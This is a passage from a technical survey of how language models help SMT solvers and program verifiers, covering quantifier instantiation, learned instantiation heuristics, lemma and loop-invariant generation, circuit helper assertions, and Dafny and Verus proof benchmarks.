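
LinguaArray's 164 and 165 refutations are only slightly more than the 155 that cvc5's competition settings, which try several strategies in turn, found without a language model. The cvc5 baseline in the table refuted only 41 formulas because Lv and colleagues chose the setting that solved the most formulas overall, and that setting was strong on satisfiable ones. Another setting refuted 136 formulas but found only 53 satisfiable ones.

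Lv and colleagues therefore also counted the problems that at least one conventional configuration solved, using Z3, the competition settings and 20 other cvc5 settings. Together these configurations solved 623 problems. LinguaArray with Z3 solved 701, including 256 that none of these configurations solved. It solved 445 of the 623 and missed the other 178. Combining LinguaArray with all the conventional configurations would solve 879 problems, or 87%.

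At least half of the 178 have an unrelated cause. Z3 fails with an internal error on problems that mix quantifiers, arrays and floating-point numbers, so LinguaArray with Z3 solved none of the 137 such problems in the test, while the cvc5 competition settings solved 89. The conventional union also had far more computing time, up to 20 minutes for each of 22 configurations, or more than seven hours per problem.

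On the floating-point problems, a language model adds little to what cvc5 solves on its own. SMT-COMP's *ABVFPLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025) reports that cvc5 solved 54 of 77 problems, the same number LinguaArray solved with cvc5. In the other category, cvc5 solved 37 of 60, according to SMT-COMP's *ABVFP (Single Query Track)* (2025), and LinguaArray solved 43.

The largest gains were on arrays of fixed-width integers, a category called ABV. cvc5 won this category in the 2025 competition by solving 1,315 of 2,487 problems, or 53% (SMT-COMP, *ABV (Single Query Track)*, 2025). With its competition settings, it also solved 53% of the 400 problems that Lv and colleagues sampled, so their rerun is reasonably comparable to the competition. LinguaArray with Z3 solved 86% of the sample. Its lead came entirely from satisfiable formulas, where it solved 270 and cvc5 solved 130. On unsatisfiable formulas,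 cvc5 solved 82 and LinguaArray solved 74.

LinguaArray with Z3 took an average of 77 seconds on the problems it solved, compared with 0.8 seconds for Z3 alone on the problems Z3 solved. Running the solver for a few seconds before calling the model would probably remove most of this extra time on easy problems.

The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse overall than the ordinary version, although it solved more problems in its first round with Z3 (586 compared with about 509). Its answers often took nearly 600 seconds, so it had time for at most two rounds. A faster reasoning model might keep the first-round advantage without the delay.

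Repeated runs also solved different problems. Lv and colleagues ran the system three times with DeepSeek's next model, V4-Flash, and it solved 685, 692 and 692 problems. Only 602 were solved every time, and 762 were solved at least once. The total varied little, but running the system again may solve a particular problem it missed the first time.

### Small learned models inside the solver

A solver can also fail by generating too many instances, because each instance can create new terms that lead to further instances. With hundreds of quantified statements, the useful instances soon make up a tiny part of the formula.

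Jakubův, Janota and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5*, trained a small model to decide which statements cvc5 should instantiate. They ran the solver on problems from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of computer-checked mathematics, and recorded which statements produced an instance that the final proof used. Only 15.7% of the examples from their strongest strategy were useful in this way.

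The model is a sequence of decision trees whose only inputs are symbol counts, such as the number of equalities and function symbols in a statement, and the same counts for the whole problem. The first tree starts by checking whether the statement contains an equality. The inputs don't include function names, so the trees can't use them to recognise a familiar theorem.

The trees give each statement a score between 0 and 1, and cvc5 instantiates the statement in a given round if its score exceeds a fresh random number. A statement with a score of 0.2 is therefore instantiated in about one round out of five. This keeps a mistaken low score from permanently excluding a statement the proof needs.

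On 2,896 problems held out of training, the trees raised the number solved by the best single strategy from 1,443 to 1,781, within a 60-second limit that included prediction time. That strategy alone beat the best portfolio of six strategies without the trees, which solved 1,614. Six strategies with the trees solved 1,960. The comparison slightly favours the portfolio without the trees, because its strategies were chosen using the test problems, whereas those with the trees were chosen on separate problems.

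Choosing statements at random did not produce this gain. Much like restarting cvc5 with a different random seed, which typically adds about 2%, it solved some new problems and failed on others that had been solved before.

Trees trained on the runs of one strategy also improved seven of the nine others by more than 20%. The main limit is that the Mizar problems resemble one another and involve only equality and uninterpreted functions. Jakubův and colleagues expect more varied collections to be much harder to learn from.

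Researchers have also used decision trees to choose terms, which is closer to what LinguaArray does. In *Towards Learning Quantifier Instantiation in SMT*, Janota, Piepenbrock and Piotrowski (2022) trained trees to rank the available terms, which let cvc5 solve more formulas with fewer instantiations.

An even simpler method learns while the solver runs. Jakubův and Janota (2025), in *Quantifier Instantiations*, counted how often each symbol appeared in the terms that cvc5's usual methods chose, and generated more terms from those counts. They also tried inverting the counts some of the time to make rare symbols more likely. They tested on 8,024 problems with integer arithmetic, with a ten-second limit.

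| Terms added to cvc5's own | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (default cvc5) | 3,077 |
| Constants chosen uniformly at random | 3,575 |
| Constants weighted by past use | 3,570 |
| Weighted, with the weights inverted half the time | 3,613 |

Random constants alone raised the total by 16%, and learning from past choices did not improve on this. The inverted version was the best of 110 variants, all scored on the same problems, so its lead of 38 over random choice may be luck. Longer terms did worse than constants. The overall gain may also be overstated, because the researchers picked this set of problems after a preliminary test suggested that the method worked well on it.

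Nobody has tested the trees and a language model on the same problems, so their gains can't be compared directly. The trees add little to the running time and run inside the solver without a network connection, which SMT-COMP requires. But the trees of Jakubův and colleagues only choose which quantified statements to instantiate, and cvc5 still chooses the terms. A language model can write a term that the solver has not yet built, such as d/2 in the example with f and g.

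When a proof needs induction, no instantiation is enough, because the solver needs a new statement that isn't an instance of anything in the formula.

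## Can a language model supply the lemmas and invariants a solver needs?

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 0, and then that it holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. Some solvers can set up both steps themselves, but the second often fails because it needs another fact. The same problem arises with loops in programs and clock cycles in circuits, because proving a statement about every pass or cycle also requires induction. Language models can often guess the missing fact. Their guesses have helped most with recursive functions and circuits, and least with C programs that the strongest verifier had several minutes to work on.

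### Why a solver gets stuck

Suppose addition follows two rules: 0 + y = y, and (x + 1) + y = (x + y) + 1. A solver can show that 3 + 0 = 3 by applying the second rule three times and the first rule once. To prove x + 0 = x for every x, it assumes the opposite, that some number c has c + 0 ≠ c. If c is 0, the first rule gives a contradiction. Otherwise c = d + 1 for some d, and the second rule gives d + 0 ≠ d, which is the same problem again, so the solver can repeat these steps forever.

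Induction stops the regress by letting the solver assume that c is the smallest counterexample. Since d is smaller than c, d + 0 = d must hold, which is a contradiction. cvc5 can add this assumption automatically.

Proving by induction that multiplication is commutative, x · y = y · x, requires a lemma. The rules for multiplication are 0 · y = 0 and (x + 1) · y = x · y + y. In the induction step, the solver assumes x · y = y · x for a given x and every y, and has to show that (x + 1) · y = y · (x + 1). The left side becomes x · y + y by the second rule, and then y · x + y by the assumption. The right side doesn't simplify, because the rules act only on the first factor and y is unknown. The proof needs the lemma y · x + y = y · (x + 1).

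Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?*, gave this goal to cvc5, which failed to prove it in 20 minutes. cvc5 looks for lemmas by listing equations from short to long and discarding those it can quickly rule out. On this problem it found true but useless equations, such as x + 1 = 1 + x, and slowed down as the equations grew. Vampire, a first-order theorem prover, instead replaces a repeated expression in the goal with a new variable, which works only when the lemma is a more general form of the goal.

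### Asking a model for the lemma

Feng and colleagues used two prompts. The first tells the model to transform one side of the equation into the other, step by step, and to output any step it can't justify as a conjecture. For multiplication, this produces the lemma above. cvc5 can prove the goal from the lemma but can't prove the lemma, so the system makes the lemma a new goal. The model then proposes a further conjecture:

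(y · x + x) + (y + 1) = (y · x + y) + (x + 1)

cvc5 can't prove this one either. The second prompt asks the model to simplify or generalise the goal, and the model replaces y · x with a new variable t. The result, (t + x) + (y + 1) = (t + y) + (x + 1), involves only addition. cvc5 proves it, which completes the whole chain.

The system spends up to one second checking each conjecture before using it. It rejects conjectures that have syntax errors, copy the goal, or contradict the rules, such as x + 0 = 0, because a solver could prove anything from a contradiction. If the check misses a false conjecture, the system must still prove it later and will fail.

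The system checks that the conjectures are enough to prove the goal before it tries to prove them, which avoids spending time on proofs of useless facts. It then applies the same procedure to each conjecture, up to a fixed depth, with at most three queries per prompt at each goal.

The table shows how many problems each method solved within 20 minutes. Feng and colleagues used the model Qwen3-235B and the solver cvc5. The plain prompt only asks for helpful lemmas.

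| Problem set | Problems | cvc5 | Vampire | Plain prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive data types | 241 | 150 | 160 | 160 | 212 |
| Similar problems with built-in integers | 168 | 76 | 58 | 88 | 134 |
| AutoProof | 141 | 34 | 3 | 42 | 65 |
| IndBen | 156 | 34 | 122 | 89 | 114 |
| Total | 706 | 293 | 343 | 379 | 525 |

The system solved 182 more problems than Vampire, a gain of 53% over Vampire's total. The paper's summary gives the gain as around 25%, which is the increase as a share of all 706 problems (26%).

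cvc5 and Vampire are good at different problems, so a portfolio of the two is a stronger baseline. Taking the better solver on each set gives 392 problems, and running both on every problem would solve at least that many. The system's lead over the pair is therefore at most 133. Longer time limits would not help cvc5 much. It ran four configurations in parallel and solved no more problems in 20 minutes than in 6.

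Much of the gain came from the prompts. With them, Qwen solved 146 more problems than with the plain prompt, and GPT-5 solved 102 more, reaching 552. The quick filter raised the average over three runs only from 514 to 521. The whole run with Qwen cost about $4.

### A loop and its invariant

The following loop adds up the first n odd numbers, where n is at least 0. The sum should be n².

```
i = 0
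s = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
```

A verifier can prove this for every n from the loop invariant "s = i² and i ≤ n". It asks a solver to confirm three things:

- **Start:** i and s are both 0, so s = i², and i ≤ n because n is at least 0.
- **Each pass:** if s = i² and i < n before a pass, the new s is i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)², which is the square of the new i. The new i is at most n.
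- **Exit:** the loop stops when i ≥ n. Together with i ≤ n, this gives i = n, so s = n².

For each check, the solver looks for values that would make it fail. If a model guesses only "s = i²", the first two checks pass, but the solver finds a counterexample to the third: n = 3, i = 5 and s = 25. With these values, the loop has stopped and s = i² holds, but s is not 9. The loop never reaches these values, but the invariant doesn't rule them out.

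The guess "s = i" holds at the start and after the first pass but fails after the second, so a quick test might miss the mistake. The solver finds the counterexample i = 1 and s = 1, from which the next pass gives i = 2 and s = 4.

The guess "s ≥ i" is true in every run, but it also fails the second check. The solver returns the state i = −5 and s = −5, and one pass through the loop changes it to i = −4 and s = −14. A real run never has a negative i. A state that satisfies the guess but leads to one that doesn't is called a counterexample to induction, and the program may never reach it. Adding "i ≥ 0" fixes the guess.

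A counterexample to induction therefore means that the guess may be false, or true but too weak to prove by itself. A system can identify many false guesses by running the program for a limited number of passes, since a guess that is violated in a real run is false.

### Combining partly right guesses

A model may give different parts of an invariant in different answers. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) describes Loopy, a Microsoft Research system that pools the statements from several answers and searches them for a set that works. The search uses Houdini, an algorithm from 2001 that repeatedly discards statements that fail.

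Suppose one answer for the loop above is "s = i²", and another is "i ≤ n, s = i and i ≤ 10". Neither works alone. Houdini pools the four statements, all of which hold at the start. It then assumes all four before a pass through the loop and checks each one afterwards. Assuming both s = i² and s = i limits i to 0 or 1. From i = 1, a pass gives s = 4 and i = 2, so Houdini discards "s = i". It keeps "i ≤ 10" for now, because i was at most 1 before the pass.

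In the second round, Houdini no longer assumes "s = i", so i can be 10. The next pass through the loop makes it 11, and Houdini discards "i ≤ 10". The third round discards nothing, and the remaining statements, "s = i²" and "i ≤ n", pass the exit check. Every round but the last removes at least one statement, so the number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

Kamath and colleagues tested Loopy with GPT-4 on 469 correct C programs with one loop each. With 15 answers per program, GPT-4 gave a complete invariant for 293 programs. Adding Houdini raised the number to 383, and replacing seven of the 15 answers with attempts to repair earlier ones raised it to 398.

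Houdini can only remove statements, so it can't build a statement joined by "or" if none of the model's answers contains it. Of the 71 programs that Loopy failed to verify, 44 needed such a statement. One program that Loopy did verify starts with x = 1 and an arbitrary y. While x ≤ 10, it sets y to 10 − x and adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y < 10 at the end. The statement "y < 10" can be false before the first pass, so Houdini would discard it. The invariant needs a statement such as "x = 1 or y < 10". GPT-4 found an invariant of this form on its fourth repair attempt.

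*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same program to explain its system, VeriBMC. The model may generate the guess "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11", which fails as a whole. VeriBMC splits the guess at the "and" and checks each part separately. It rejects y = 0 and keeps the second part, which is enough for the proof when combined with x ≥ 1.

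VeriBMC found "x ≥ 1" without a language model. Before calling one, it tries simple comparisons between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the program, and keeps those it can prove. This program has at most 60 such comparisons.

### How much do verifiers leave for the model?

VeriBMC first runs ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, without any invariant. This phase settled 114 of 499 programs, and the fixed comparisons settled another 75. Solving another 248 required a language model, and no configuration solved the remaining 62.

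ESBMC left 385 programs open. GPT-OSS-120B, a model with 120 billion parameters, solved 314 of them (82%), and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, solved 229 (59%). Counting only the 323 programs that some configuration solved would overstate the models' success rates, because it leaves out the 62 that no configuration solved.

The comparisons helped only the weaker models. Llama solved 342 of the 499 programs with the full system and 307 without the comparisons and the splitting of guesses. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the simple comparisons itself, solved 431 with the full system and 428 without those two parts, a difference no larger than the one between repeated runs of the full system.

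Pirzada and colleagues also ran three conventional verifiers on the same machine, with a limit of 10 minutes per program. The table shows how many programs each solved. The first four sets come from earlier work on generating invariants, and VeriBMC's column shows the results of its best single configuration.

| Programs | Number | ESBMC | 2ls | CPAchecker | VeriBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | 133 | 71 | 85 | 97 | 133 |
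| LaM4Inv, from a software verification contest | 99 | 14 | 27 | 55 | 94 |
| LaM4Inv, from a program synthesis contest | 84 | 13 | 21 | 46 | 78 |
| Nonlinear arithmetic | 50 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 41 |
| Loop programs from SV-COMP, unfiltered | 154 | 43 | 57 | 76 | 85 |

The total is 520 because it includes 21 programs that fail through integer overflow. VeriBMC's lead is largest on nonlinear arithmetic, where an invariant may contain squares or products, as in "s = i²". On the unfiltered programs from SV-COMP, the annual contest for software verifiers, it solved only nine more than CPAchecker. These programs may contain arrays, pointers and several loops, which the earlier sets mostly lack. The models had probably seen some of the public programs in training.

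The comparison leaves out Ultimate Automizer, the strongest verifier in several other studies. On Loopy's 469 programs, Ultimate Automizer solved 430, 32 more than Loopy did with GPT-4. Loopy solved 31 programs that Ultimate Automizer could not, so running both would solve 461.

The choice of programs can also exaggerate a model's contribution. In *Lemur*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023) had GPT-4 propose a statement, and a verifier checked first whether the goal followed from it and then whether the statement was true. One program starts x at 0 and adds 4 on each pass, and the goal is to prove that x never equals 30. GPT-4 proposed that x is always divisible by 4, although the program contains no division. In a contest, 19 of 24 verifiers had failed on a similar program. Wu and colleagues also picked 47 programs that neither ESBMC nor Ultimate Automizer could solve in 10 minutes. Lemur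 solved 25 of these, while the two verifiers solved one each. On 133 programs chosen without regard to the verifiers' failures, Lemur solved 107 and ESBMC solved 68.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this selection in *Quokka*. They took 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP and asked each model for a single invariant. Two copies of Ultimate Automizer then ran in parallel, one trying to prove the invariant and the other trying to prove the goal while assuming it. With invariants from GPT-5.2, this method solved 21 programs that Ultimate Automizer could not solve alone when the limit was 60 seconds, and one when the limit was 500 seconds.

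On these programs, the model mostly saved time, and a single good invariant can save a lot of it. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) gives the example of a program that divides integers by repeated doubling. Ultimate Automizer found an invariant with 18 separate cases, many of them for particular powers of two, and took 214 seconds. A small trained model proposed a · y = b, which covers all the cases, and the proof then took 5.4 seconds, including the model's running time.

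### What to send back after a failed guess

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the ESBMC verifier, describes the usual procedure. The language model receives a program loop, the surrounding code and the goal, and proposes several invariants. ESBMC keeps the ones it can prove and returns the others to the model for another try.

Experiments give conflicting results on whether the model should also see the solver's counterexamples. The strongest evidence in favour comes from NeuroInv, the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025). On 150 Java programs, a plain prompt succeeded on 66.4%. NeuroInv's prompts, which have the model reason backwards from the goal, reached 84.7% without help from the verifier. This rose to 99.5% when the system could repair its guesses using counterexamples from OpenJML, a verifier for Java. On ten longer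 programs, averaging seven loops each, NeuroInv reached 62% and the plain prompt 14%. The paper reports no results for a conventional verifier working alone, so its figures don't measure how much the model adds to one.

Pirzada and colleagues found that giving the model raw counterexamples didn't help and often made results worse, especially for small models. They attribute this to the length of the counterexamples, since models tend to lose track of details in long inputs. VeriBMC instead gives the model three short lists: the statements VeriBMC has proved, those it has refuted and those it couldn't settle. Of the programs that VeriBMC solved with a model, 65% took only one attempt, and so needed no feedback, and 85% took at most five.

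### Invariants for circuits

A circuit's registers change at every clock tick, so each tick is like one pass of an endless loop. A hardware model checker has to show that a property holds in every state the circuit can reach from reset. Engineers add invariants, called helper assertions, to help the checker do this.

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A circuit adds three inputs a, b and c in two different orders. After the first clock tick, its registers hold r1 = a + b, r2 = c, r3 = a + c and r4 = b. After the second, d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4. The property d1 = d2 is true but can't be proved on its own, because the solver may start from an unreachable state where d1 = d2 but r1 + r2 ≠ r3 + r4. Adding the helper invariant r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 rules out all such states.

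Finding that equation is hard for IC3, the method behind many leading hardware checkers. IC3 repeatedly finds a bad state, proves that the circuit can't reach it within a given number of ticks, and records a clause that excludes it and as many similar states as possible. These clauses are built from individual bits, so they can't express the equation directly. The lowest bit alone needs eight clauses, and because of the carries between bits, the total grows exponentially with register width.

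Another method, k-induction, assumes that the property has held for k ticks in a row and proves that it holds at the next one. A larger k rules out unreachable states that lead to a violation within a few ticks. It can't rule out an unreachable cycle that leads to a violation, because the circuit could stay in the cycle for any number of ticks first. Requiring that no state repeats would solve this, but the check takes more computation as k grows.

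In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write the missing helper lemmas for 109 tasks, most of them small designs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 94, and six models, each run with several prompt settings, solved 98 between them. Eighteen of the 109 tasks also appeared as worked examples in the prompts. Adding counterexamples to the feedback lowered the models' performance.

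The researchers then picked the 31 tasks that took at least one of three solvers more than 10 minutes, and gave every method an hour.

| Method | Solved, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| All models and settings combined | 27 |
| JasperGold | 25 |
| rIC3 | 13 |
| VC Formal | 13 |
| The three solvers combined | 30 |

JasperGold and VC Formal are commercial tools, and rIC3 is an open-source checker based on IC3. Almost every task that one solver failed to solve was easy for another, and the models solved only one task that all three had missed. The task set is also biased against the solvers, since it includes only tasks that at least one of them struggled with.

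In a harder test, Su and colleagues used 222 checks of whether three small processors follow the RISC-V instruction set. Two engines of rIC3 and another checker, AVR, had five hours for each check and between them solved 146. CIll then tried the remaining 76 with GPT-5.2. It solved all five of these for the processor NERV and all 38 for PicoRV32, one of them after the time limit, which raised the total to 189. Some checks took several attempts. The multiplication and division checks replaced the real operations with simpler ones, and CIll failed when the researchers restored the real ones.

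CIll solved none of the 33 for the third processor, SERV, which handles one bit at a time. An addition on SERV takes about one clock cycle per bit, so the shortest run that exposes a false helper can last nearly 100 cycles. CIll's search for such runs usually ended too early, so it missed false helpers.

Unlike Peled and colleagues, Su and colleagues found a use for counterexamples. Their tool, CIll, first removes every value that doesn't contribute to the failure. The model then looks up individual signals by name, instead of getting the whole counterexample in its prompt. CIll also runs IC3 on each new helper, which reduces the model's work because IC3 can often supply the smaller facts that the helper still needs.

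Reusing helpers from a finished proof can shorten a later one. CIll took about two hours to prove PicoRV32's instruction for adding a constant, but 20 minutes when it started from the helpers for ordinary addition, with the variable names matched by hand.

The largest gains so far come from AFRA, a system from NVIDIA and the University of California, Los Angeles. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. They analyzed earlier proofs and found that helper assertions depend on one another in layers, so one missing assertion can make dozens of others fail. The model then receives many counterexamples, few of which help identify the cause.

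AFRA therefore searches first for cycles of unreachable states, which no value of k can remove, and has the model write helpers that break them. The model then deals with the other counterexamples, where it may also choose a larger k. The model can also add registers that record history, such as how many packets have passed each stage of a network card. The system rejects any added code that could affect the circuit, and it counts a property as proved only if the checker has proved every helper its proof uses.

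Ding and colleagues tested 587 properties from 13 families of designs, five of them from commercial chips. AFRA with GPT-6.1 proved 80.5% on average across the families, compared with 36.4% for the best other method and 10.8% for rIC3 alone. One of the other methods, CIll, used the same model, so AFRA's lead over it comes from how AFRA uses the model. AFRA was also the only method to prove all 104 properties of a commercial design with 68,400 lines of code.

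JasperGold checked the proofs for the commercial designs in a median of 7.3 minutes with the helpers, but had not finished after 12 hours without them. That excludes the time the model needed to find the helpers, and a single round took more than an hour in a basic version of the loop. More than half of the 587 properties come from private designs, so other groups can't repeat that part of the test.

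Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to write helpers. They scored each attempt by how much of a known proof was still missing, giving more weight to helpers in the upper layers. Most attempts prove nothing, so rewarding only finished proofs would have given the model almost nothing to learn from. Training the model on its higher-scoring attempts helped raise the share of properties it proved by 9.9 percentage points.

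## How well do models write proofs for verifiers that run on SMT solvers?

In verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, the user writes invariants, lemmas and other hints, and an SMT solver fills in the rest of the proof. Models from 2026 restore the missing hints in about nine out of ten small Dafny programs when they can read the verifier's error messages and retry up to 20 times. They do much worse on large systems whose proofs need hundreds of lemmas that the models must write themselves.

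### From a program to a formula

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the programmer specifies a function with preconditions (`requires`), which must hold when the function is called, and postconditions (`ensures`), which must hold when it returns. The verifier turns the code and its specification into formulas called verification conditions and sends them to an SMT solver, usually Z3.

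Dafny builds these formulas by working backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, which is exactly what must hold before the code runs for the postcondition to hold afterwards. If the code is `x := x + 1` and the postcondition is x > 0, the weakest precondition is x + 1 > 0. If the stated precondition is x ≥ 0, the verification condition is "x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 > 0". The solver finds no counterexample, so the code is verified.

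If the solver gets stuck, the programmer adds hints, which the compiler later removes. One kind of hint is an assertion, a statement that the solver must prove at that point and can then use. The following lemma needs one:

```
function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else s[0] + Sum(s[1..])
}

lemma SumSplit(s: seq<int>, i: int)
  requires 0 <= i <= |s|
  ensures Sum(s[..i] + s[i..]) == Sum(s)
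{
  assert s[..i] + s[i..] == s;
}
```

Here `s[..i]` is the first i entries of the sequence s, `s[i..]` is the rest, and `+` joins them. The lemma states that cutting a sequence in two and rejoining it leaves its sum unchanged. Without the assertion, Dafny rejects the lemma. The solver has a rule that two sequences with the same length and the same entries are equal, but the rule's pattern matches only where the problem compares two sequences, and the lemma compares two sums. The assertion adds the missing comparison. The solver then proves that the sequences agree at every position and are therefore equal, so their sums are equal too.

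### Competition mathematics in Dafny

In *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) measured how much such hints help the solver. They translated miniF2F, a set of 488 competition and course problems in mathematics, from Lean into Dafny, making each problem a lemma with an empty body. They ran Dafny on the empty proofs of the 244 test problems, then asked models to write hints for the problems Dafny had failed to prove. Each model had four separate attempts per problem and could correct each attempt up to three times after reading the error messages.

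| Who wrote the hints | Problems verified, out of 244 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 106 | 43.4% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 119 | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 136 | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 | 62.7% |

Every row uses the same verifier and problems, so any difference from the first row comes from the hints. Of the 149 problems that Dafny could not prove alone, Opus 4.6 solved 58 and GPT-OSS 20B solved 11. There is no control with random hints, so some of the easier problems may not have needed a good model.

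The solver alone solved the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to prove that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor greater than 1. Lean's `grind`, a tactic that works much like an SMT solver, solved 79 of the 244 problems by itself, including 12 that Dafny missed.

Some of the models' hints supplied a real mathematical idea. One 1964 Olympiad problem asks for a proof that

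a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Claude Sonnet 4 stated as a separate lemma that twice the difference between the two sides equals

(a − b)²(a + b − c) + (b − c)²(b + c − a) + (c − a)²(c + a − b).

Each term is a square times a number that is positive because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. The inequality follows immediately, but a solver is unlikely to find that identity by itself.

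Other hints stated only trivial facts. One problem asks for a proof that pq − (p + q) is never 194 for primes p and q between 4 and 18. If it were 194, (p − 1)(q − 1) would be 195, which is impossible because both factors are even and 195 is odd. The proof by Qwen 3 Coder 30B only asserts that 195 is odd and that 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16 are even. The solver can check each of these facts instantly, so the assertions probably helped by putting the right terms into its search, as in the lemma about sums.

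These results show that a model helps the solver, but they don't establish the reverse, because a Dafny proof can't be tested without a solver. Bakšys and colleagues note that a specialised system has solved 99.2% of miniF2F in Lean, using far more computation than their models did. They attribute their models' remaining failures to proofs that broke after small changes, limited Dafny training data (some models wrote Lean syntax) and facts missing from their small library.

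### DafnyBench, 2024 to 2026

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) provides the longest record of progress. It contains 782 verified Dafny programs, most of them from GitHub, with all the assertions and loop invariants removed. Models were asked to put back enough of these hints for each program to verify. After a failure, the model received Dafny's error message and tried again. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same programs, with a system that also has a second model review each proposal and keeps notes on lessons from earlier attempts.

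| Year | Model | Attempts | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | – | 26.9% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | up to 10 | 59.3% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | up to 10 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 54.6% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 with AxDafny | up to 20 | 88.9% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 68.5% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | up to 20 | 92.7% |

On the first try, GPT-5.5 did no better than the best models of 2024, which succeeded on about 54% of the programs. With further attempts, GPT-5.5 gained 34 percentage points, most of them in the first five rounds, while the 2024 models levelled off at about 65% after five attempts.

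Other results from this period are similar. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a rerun with newer models in which the best single model solved about 89% of the problems, and about 96% were solved by at least one model. DafnyPro, which retrieves hints from a library prepared by people, reached 86.2%, and 76.2% without the library.

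All of these scores may be too high, because the GitHub files date from before the end of 2023 and later models have probably trained on the original proofs. Breen and colleagues therefore translated 250 recent programming-contest problems into Dafny specifications, for which a model has to write both the program and the proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the problems in one attempt. AxDafny solved 56.4% overall, but only 28% of the hardest 50.

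### From small Rust functions to whole systems

Work on Verus started with small functions. AutoVerus, a 2024 system, has separate language model agents draft a proof, refine it and repair it using the verifier's errors. With GPT-4o, it proved more than 90% of 150 small tasks, now called VerusBench, which need about 11 lines of proof each. AutoVerus's score depends heavily on the set-up. *KVerus* (2026) reports that AutoVerus proved only 87 of the same 150 tasks, two fewer than a simple baseline, while KVerus proved 132.

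*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 functions and lemmas from eight real, verified Rust projects, including operating-system components and storage software. The tasks average 54 lines of proof and 498 lines of specification. In the standard version, the model can use the helper lemmas that the original developers stated. A harder version, with 460 tasks, removes these lemmas.

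The VeriContest benchmark (2026) consists of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust with their specifications. For the *SeVerus* benchmark, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) took top-level functions and theorems from six verified projects, removed all the lemmas below them, and had agents work in the full repository without internet access.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
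| VerusBench, 150 small functions | GPT-4o with AutoVerus, 2024 | several, with error messages | over 90% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, 849 tasks | o4-mini, 2025 | until the agent stops | 17% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, 849 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | until the agent stops | 94% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, 460 tasks without helper lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | until the agent stops | 87% |
| VeriContest, main set of 946 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 1 | 14% |
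| VeriContest, 50 longest proofs | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | up to 10 | 98% |
| SeVerus, 60 targets without helper lemmas | GPT-6 Sol, 2026 | up to $5 each time | 87% |

The two VeriContest rows use different models, problems and numbers of attempts. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 problems on its first attempt and 49 within ten, at a median cost of $0.92. The reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some of them.

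A specialised agent can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Yang and colleagues built one that chooses among more than 16 proof strategies. Compared with an ordinary coding agent that could run Verus at any time, it raised o4-mini's success rate from 17% to 41% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on its first attempt for only 3% of the tasks. Fine-tuning can also improve a small model. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters did much better than o4-mini at 4% of the cost.

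Memorised proofs don't explain the results on real systems. One of the eight projects was not public when the models were trained, and Opus 4.5 proved 93% of that project's tasks. On tasks without helper lemmas, the model spent an average of $52 per task. It proved 41% of these tasks, at $96 each, on the hardest project, which verifies controllers for the cluster manager Kubernetes.

Finding the lemmas is still the main difficulty. Silva and colleagues made many versions of each target by restoring the original lemmas a few at a time. GPT-6 Sol solved the hardest version of 52 of the 60 targets, including every target with fewer than 50 versions. But the other eight targets account for most of the versions, so it reliably solved only 35% of all versions. It proved one Kubernetes theorem, which rests on 655 lemmas, only when it received nearly the whole proof. Most of its failed attempts used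 up the $5 limit, so a larger budget would probably raise these scores.

The Verus results also can't be usefully compared with a solver-only score, which is close to zero by design because Yang and colleagues removed functions that need no hints.

### Proofs that break after a harmless edit

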